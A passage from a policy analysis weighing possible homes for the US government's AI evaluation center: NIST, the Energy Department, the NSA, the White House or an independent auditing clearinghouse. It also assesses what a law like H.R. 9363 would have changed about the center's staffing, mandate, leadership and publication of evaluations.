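| Separate Commerce office | Good, but farther from NIST's laboratories | Through other agencies | Lower, as it would be closer to the secretary | Uncertain | High |
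| Energy Department | Very good on nuclear weapons and computing | Very good | Moderate; the department promotes AI for science | Mixed | Lower |
| National Security Agency | Very good on hacking, weaker on biology | Best | Low outside the security agencies | Poor | Lowest |
| White House | Very few | Good | Lowest | Poor | High whenever the president changes |
| Independent clearinghouse | Mostly in private audit firms | Poor | Highest, if it lasts | Depends on its rules | Low from Congress, higher from companies |

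A separate Commerce office would gain a director who dealt directly with the secretary, and perhaps its own budget line, which would make a cut easier to see but also easier to propose. The office would lose NIST's reputation as a neutral scientific body, which helps when publishing results that a company or a foreign government dislikes. It would also remain in the department whose mission caused the worry.

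The Energy Department is the strongest alternative on technical grounds. It holds nuclear secrets, runs national laboratories and, according to Transformer, has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The administration has also tried to protect the department's AI budget. But a small testing office could easily end up serving the department's much larger Genesis Mission, and the center would still face the old conflict between promoting AI and checking it.

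A House bill described in The Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill offered by LaHood, Moolenaar seeks to secure, protect American AI* would require the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop strategies for protecting AI technology. The NSA is probably the best place in government for tests of hacking ability, but it would be a bad home for the whole center, because businesses, universities and foreign institutes need to be able to read the findings. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, which recently blacklisted Anthropic in a quarrel, so other developers might hesitate to give it their unreleased models. The State Department has diplomats who could help with the center's international work, but it would have to build a testing team almost from scratch.

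Moving the center into the White House would solve its lack of influence but worsen most of its other problems. The center would depend on whichever advisers the president favoured at the time, and its findings would look political even when they weren't.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that chose to join, and assign an auditor to each audit. Assigning auditors would fix the main flaw in the Great American AI Act, which lets developers choose their own. The proposal is modelled partly on the auditing of public companies, whose accountants answer to an independent board.

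It proposes relying on private auditors because, in its view, two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies, so Congress can no longer count on creating a neutral one. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so it could have the same problem. Its fees would be voluntary, so companies unhappy with their audits could stop paying. Private auditors would also rarely have access to what the government knows about weapons. The clearinghouse would therefore work better alongside the center than as a replacement for it.

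For the next few years, NIST looks like the least bad home for the center. The center has a working team there and agreements with five large developers, and moving would take up a year or more of its small staff's attention. The guaranteed seat in H.R. 9363 would partly address the problem of influence at almost no cost. Transformer expects no move soon, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told it that interest in strengthening the center could rise suddenly if "some scary thing happens".

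### What a law would have changed

Suppose a law like H.R. 9363 had been in force since the end of 2024.

| Event | Would the law have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Loss of staff in 2025 | No |
| New names in 2025 and 2026 | Yes |
| Narrower mandate in June 2025 | Partly |
| Removal of Collin Burns as director in April 2026 | No |
| Center's small part in decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | Possibly |
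| Halt to public reports in June 2026 | Probably not |
| Senior officials asked to report to the White House | Probably not |
| Stopgap funding at the old rate | No |

A statute protects an office from being abolished. When the Department of Homeland Security abolished its AI board, for example, it kept its school safety board, which the law required. The AI Safety Institute survived that spring without a statute, but its staff spent months not knowing whether it would. A law would have spared them much of that uncertainty and might have helped keep people who had offers elsewhere.

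A basis in law would not have protected the jobs of the center's staff. CISA and the National Science Foundation were both established by statute, and both have lost a larger share of their staff than NIST.

The effect on the center's mandate would have depended on which bill passed. Lutnick could not have dropped a duty that Congress had written into law, though he could have chosen which duties got the most staff. The 2024 House bill included "safety" in its statement of purpose, which would have made his change of direction harder to defend. H.R. 9363 would hardly have constrained him, because its duties follow the mandate he announced.

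H.R. 9363 does not give the director a fixed term or limit the reasons for dismissal. Even under the bill, the White House could have removed Burns after four days. The secretary would have had three months from enactment to appoint the first director, but the bill sets no deadline for filling later vacancies.

The seat in White House discussions might have helped in June 2026, when officials restricted Anthropic's models. Much would have depended on whether a few hurried calls between the Treasury secretary, the chief of staff and the Commerce Department counted as an "interagency process". Another clause could have worked against the center. If a developer gives the center information, governments may not use it to regulate the developer's related activities. This encourages companies to be frank, but if lawyers read the clause broadly enough to cover test results, the Commerce Department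 might have had to ignore the center's findings on Anthropic's model when deciding whether to restrict it.

Under the committee's text, the director "may" release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This gives the decision to the director, who could cite it when refusing an order to withhold an evaluation. But the White House can dismiss the director at any time, which makes it hard to refuse. Senator Ted Budd and Representative Ro Khanna both wanted the reports to resume. A stronger law could have required the center to publish its evaluations of models that anyone can already download, with exceptions for classified details, but H.R. 9363 does not.
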